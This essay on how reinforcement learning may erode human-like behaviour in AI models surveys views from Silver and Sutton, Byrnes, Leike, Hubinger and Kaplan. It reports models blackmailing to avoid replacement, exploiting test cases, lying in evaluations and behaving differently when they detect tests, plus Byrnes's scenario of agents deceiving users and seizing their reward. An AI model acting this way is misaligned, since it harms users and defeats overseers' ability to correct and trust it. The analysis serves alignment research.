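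The original reward depended on the answer and its format, so the model had no incentive to keep its reasoning readable. This is a small example of how reinforcement learning can wear away a feature of human writing that the reward doesn't measure, although the model still used human language, with words it had learned from people.

Longer training may go further. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The researchers used a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, but they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the policy. The penalty therefore restrains each stretch of training without limiting how far the policy can move in total.

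AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, is a more extreme case. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. A program checks each step of a proof, which makes the reward very hard to game. A system can therefore learn mostly from its own experience without the old failures returning, if the reward is close to what people want. Such rewards are much harder to find outside mathematics and games.

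### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want AI to rely much more on this kind of training. They think developers are running out of useful human data. They also object to rewards based on human judgement, because an agent can't discover a better strategy if the human rater doesn't recognise it as better. Leike had made much the same point about Move 37. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

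Silver and Sutton envision agents that would learn continuously for months or years. The agents' rewards would be "grounded", meaning they measure the consequences of an action. A fitness assistant might earn a reward when its user's resting heart rate improves, and a language tutor when its student does well in exams.

More reinforcement learning would bring back several of the conditions under which game-playing agents went wrong. Agents trained this way would explore widely, act over long periods and train on measures that only stand in for what people want. A language tutor rewarded for exam results might teach a student to pass the exam without learning to speak the language, and knowing the results wouldn't fix this.

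Silver and Sutton propose to correct such problems with feedback. A neural network would choose and combine the grounded signals to suit each user's goal, and it would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction. If an agent were making too many paperclips, its reward would change in response to signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise one another's targets after noticing that someone is gaming them, and admit that it doesn't guarantee alignment. They also expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene, and think that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

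Like online feedback in Atari, ongoing training on user satisfaction should remove exploits that users notice and dislike. But bad health advice might take months to cause visible harm, and users would keep rewarding it until then. Flattery is also an easy way to satisfy users, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

Steven Byrnes replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves the central alignment problem unsolved. An agent that wants satisfied users could deceive or pressure them into giving good ratings. It would also have a reason to hide anything that might lead them to change its reward. Trial-and-error correction would then work only while the agent was too weak to interfere.

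Alex Turner objected to Bostrom that training with a reward needn't produce an agent that wants reward. That objection is weaker here, because Silver and Sutton suggest giving the agent a model of the world that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward, and letting it plan with that model. Such an agent would search for high reward when choosing what to do. Byrnes's prediction still depends on the agent being capable enough to manipulate people and on the reward failing to penalise it for doing so, and experiments with boats and spiders can't settle whether either condition would hold.

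### Leike's case for optimism

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), an essay Leike wrote after moving to Anthropic, makes the best argument that developers can keep misbehaviour under control as reinforcement learning grows. He recalls that the first heavily trained reasoning models worried him because Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to exploit test cases, o1 was often deceptive in evaluations and o3 lied a lot. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

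His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one language model tries to provoke misbehaviour in the model being tested and another judges the result. The first model might set up an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models got better at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

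Simple fixes often worked. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, Anthropic added some examples to imitate, some reinforcement learning prompts and some artificial data for the reward model. Leike says this behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

He also considered whether the models were only behaving well because they recognised the tests. While training Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to notice it was being tested. The final model noticed tests less often and misbehaved less. If its good results had depended on spotting tests, we would expect it to have misbehaved more.

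Leike calls the audits very imperfect. Developers increased reinforcement learning and improved their remedies over the same period, so the results suggest that the remedies can keep up but don't show that heavier training is harmless. Developers also keep working on a model until it does well on the audits, so its scores could improve even if it still had faults that the audits miss. The essay dates from January 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk.

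Leike adds that it would be pretty easy to make an equally capable evil version of Claude. This seems to count against the idea that pretraining holds a model's behaviour in place. If a little training can make the model either good or evil, its good behaviour depends heavily on what developers choose to reward.

Leike's other reservations concern stronger models. Most of the remedies rely on people being able to read and understand what models produce, as they still can today. He considers aligning systems beyond human understanding an unsolved problem, and his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear right answer. He plans to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, while people can still check its work, and have it solve the harder problem.

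A commenter on the essay doubted that this would be safe. Human writing currently guides a model's judgement of things like what makes a clear explanation, but that guidance may weaken as models work on problems no person has written about. If closely related models did most of the research, they might also share the same mistakes and fail to catch them. The weakening of human guidance is perhaps the most plausible way for pretraining to lose its influence, since it could happen without the model forgetting anything, as it met more and more situations that its human text doesn't cover.

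Others share parts of Leike's view. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also become better aligned, but says the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also considers most current models pretty well aligned, though he worries about training later ones on long tasks.

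### A limit that might backfire

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable their models become until they can monitor them better. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that a limit based on pretraining loss alone could make matters worse.

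In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the figures for four OpenAI models, which Anthropic scored on its own capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
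| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The first three models did almost equally well in pretraining, so nearly all the difference between them probably came later, much of it from reinforcement learning. The scores aren't exactly comparable because the tests used different settings for different models.

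A company that reached the limit could keep improving its models by adding reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path." According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. More reinforcement learning would give models more chances to learn from a faulty check.

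A limit on pretraining would thus push developers partway back to the conditions of 2017, with a weaker prior and more trial and error. The chess results suggest this would be inefficient, since models with less pretraining gained less from reinforcement learning. That might discourage companies from this approach, or lead them to use even more reinforcement learning to compensate.

The warning applies to a limit based on pretraining alone. Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan also wants to track loss, and would add tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

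### What would tell these views apart?

These writers disagree less about whether exploits will appear than about whether people will be able to correct them.

| View | Old lessons likely to return | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | Rewards need regular correction, as in Atari with online feedback | Agents keep their exploits for a long time despite feedback from users |
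| Byrnes | Agents game any reward, and may seize control of it once they are capable enough | Capable agents that plan for reward leave the feedback alone, even when they could profit from influencing it |
| Leike | Exploits appear as training grows, but modest remedies remove them | Remedies stop working outside the audits, or need ever more effort |
| Hubinger | Agents learn the wrong goal, as in CoinRun, but on long tasks | Long training on such tasks leaves behaviour elsewhere unchanged |
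| Kaplan | Agents exploit hand-written rewards, as in the boat race | Repairing the environments doesn't reduce incidents |

Falling rates of reward hacking wouldn't settle the disagreement between Leike and Byrnes, because Leike expects remedies to lower the rates and Byrnes expects capable agents to hide what they do. Researchers would learn more by tracking individual habits through training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Mixed-language reasoning, for example, might spread because it helps a model find answers, or because it happens to appear in attempts that succeed for other reasons. Rewarding readable reasoning would lower performance in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

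Researchers could also test directly whether pretraining protects against exploits by using the chess models that Shen and colleagues have released. Some of these had long pretraining and little reinforcement learning, and others the reverse. Researchers could choose pairs that solve the same number of puzzles, train both models with a checker that wrongly accepts certain bad moves, and see which adopts those moves sooner. Chess games contain no information about what a checker is for, so a second experiment would need language models that can identify a faulty test and predict that its designer would want it fixed.
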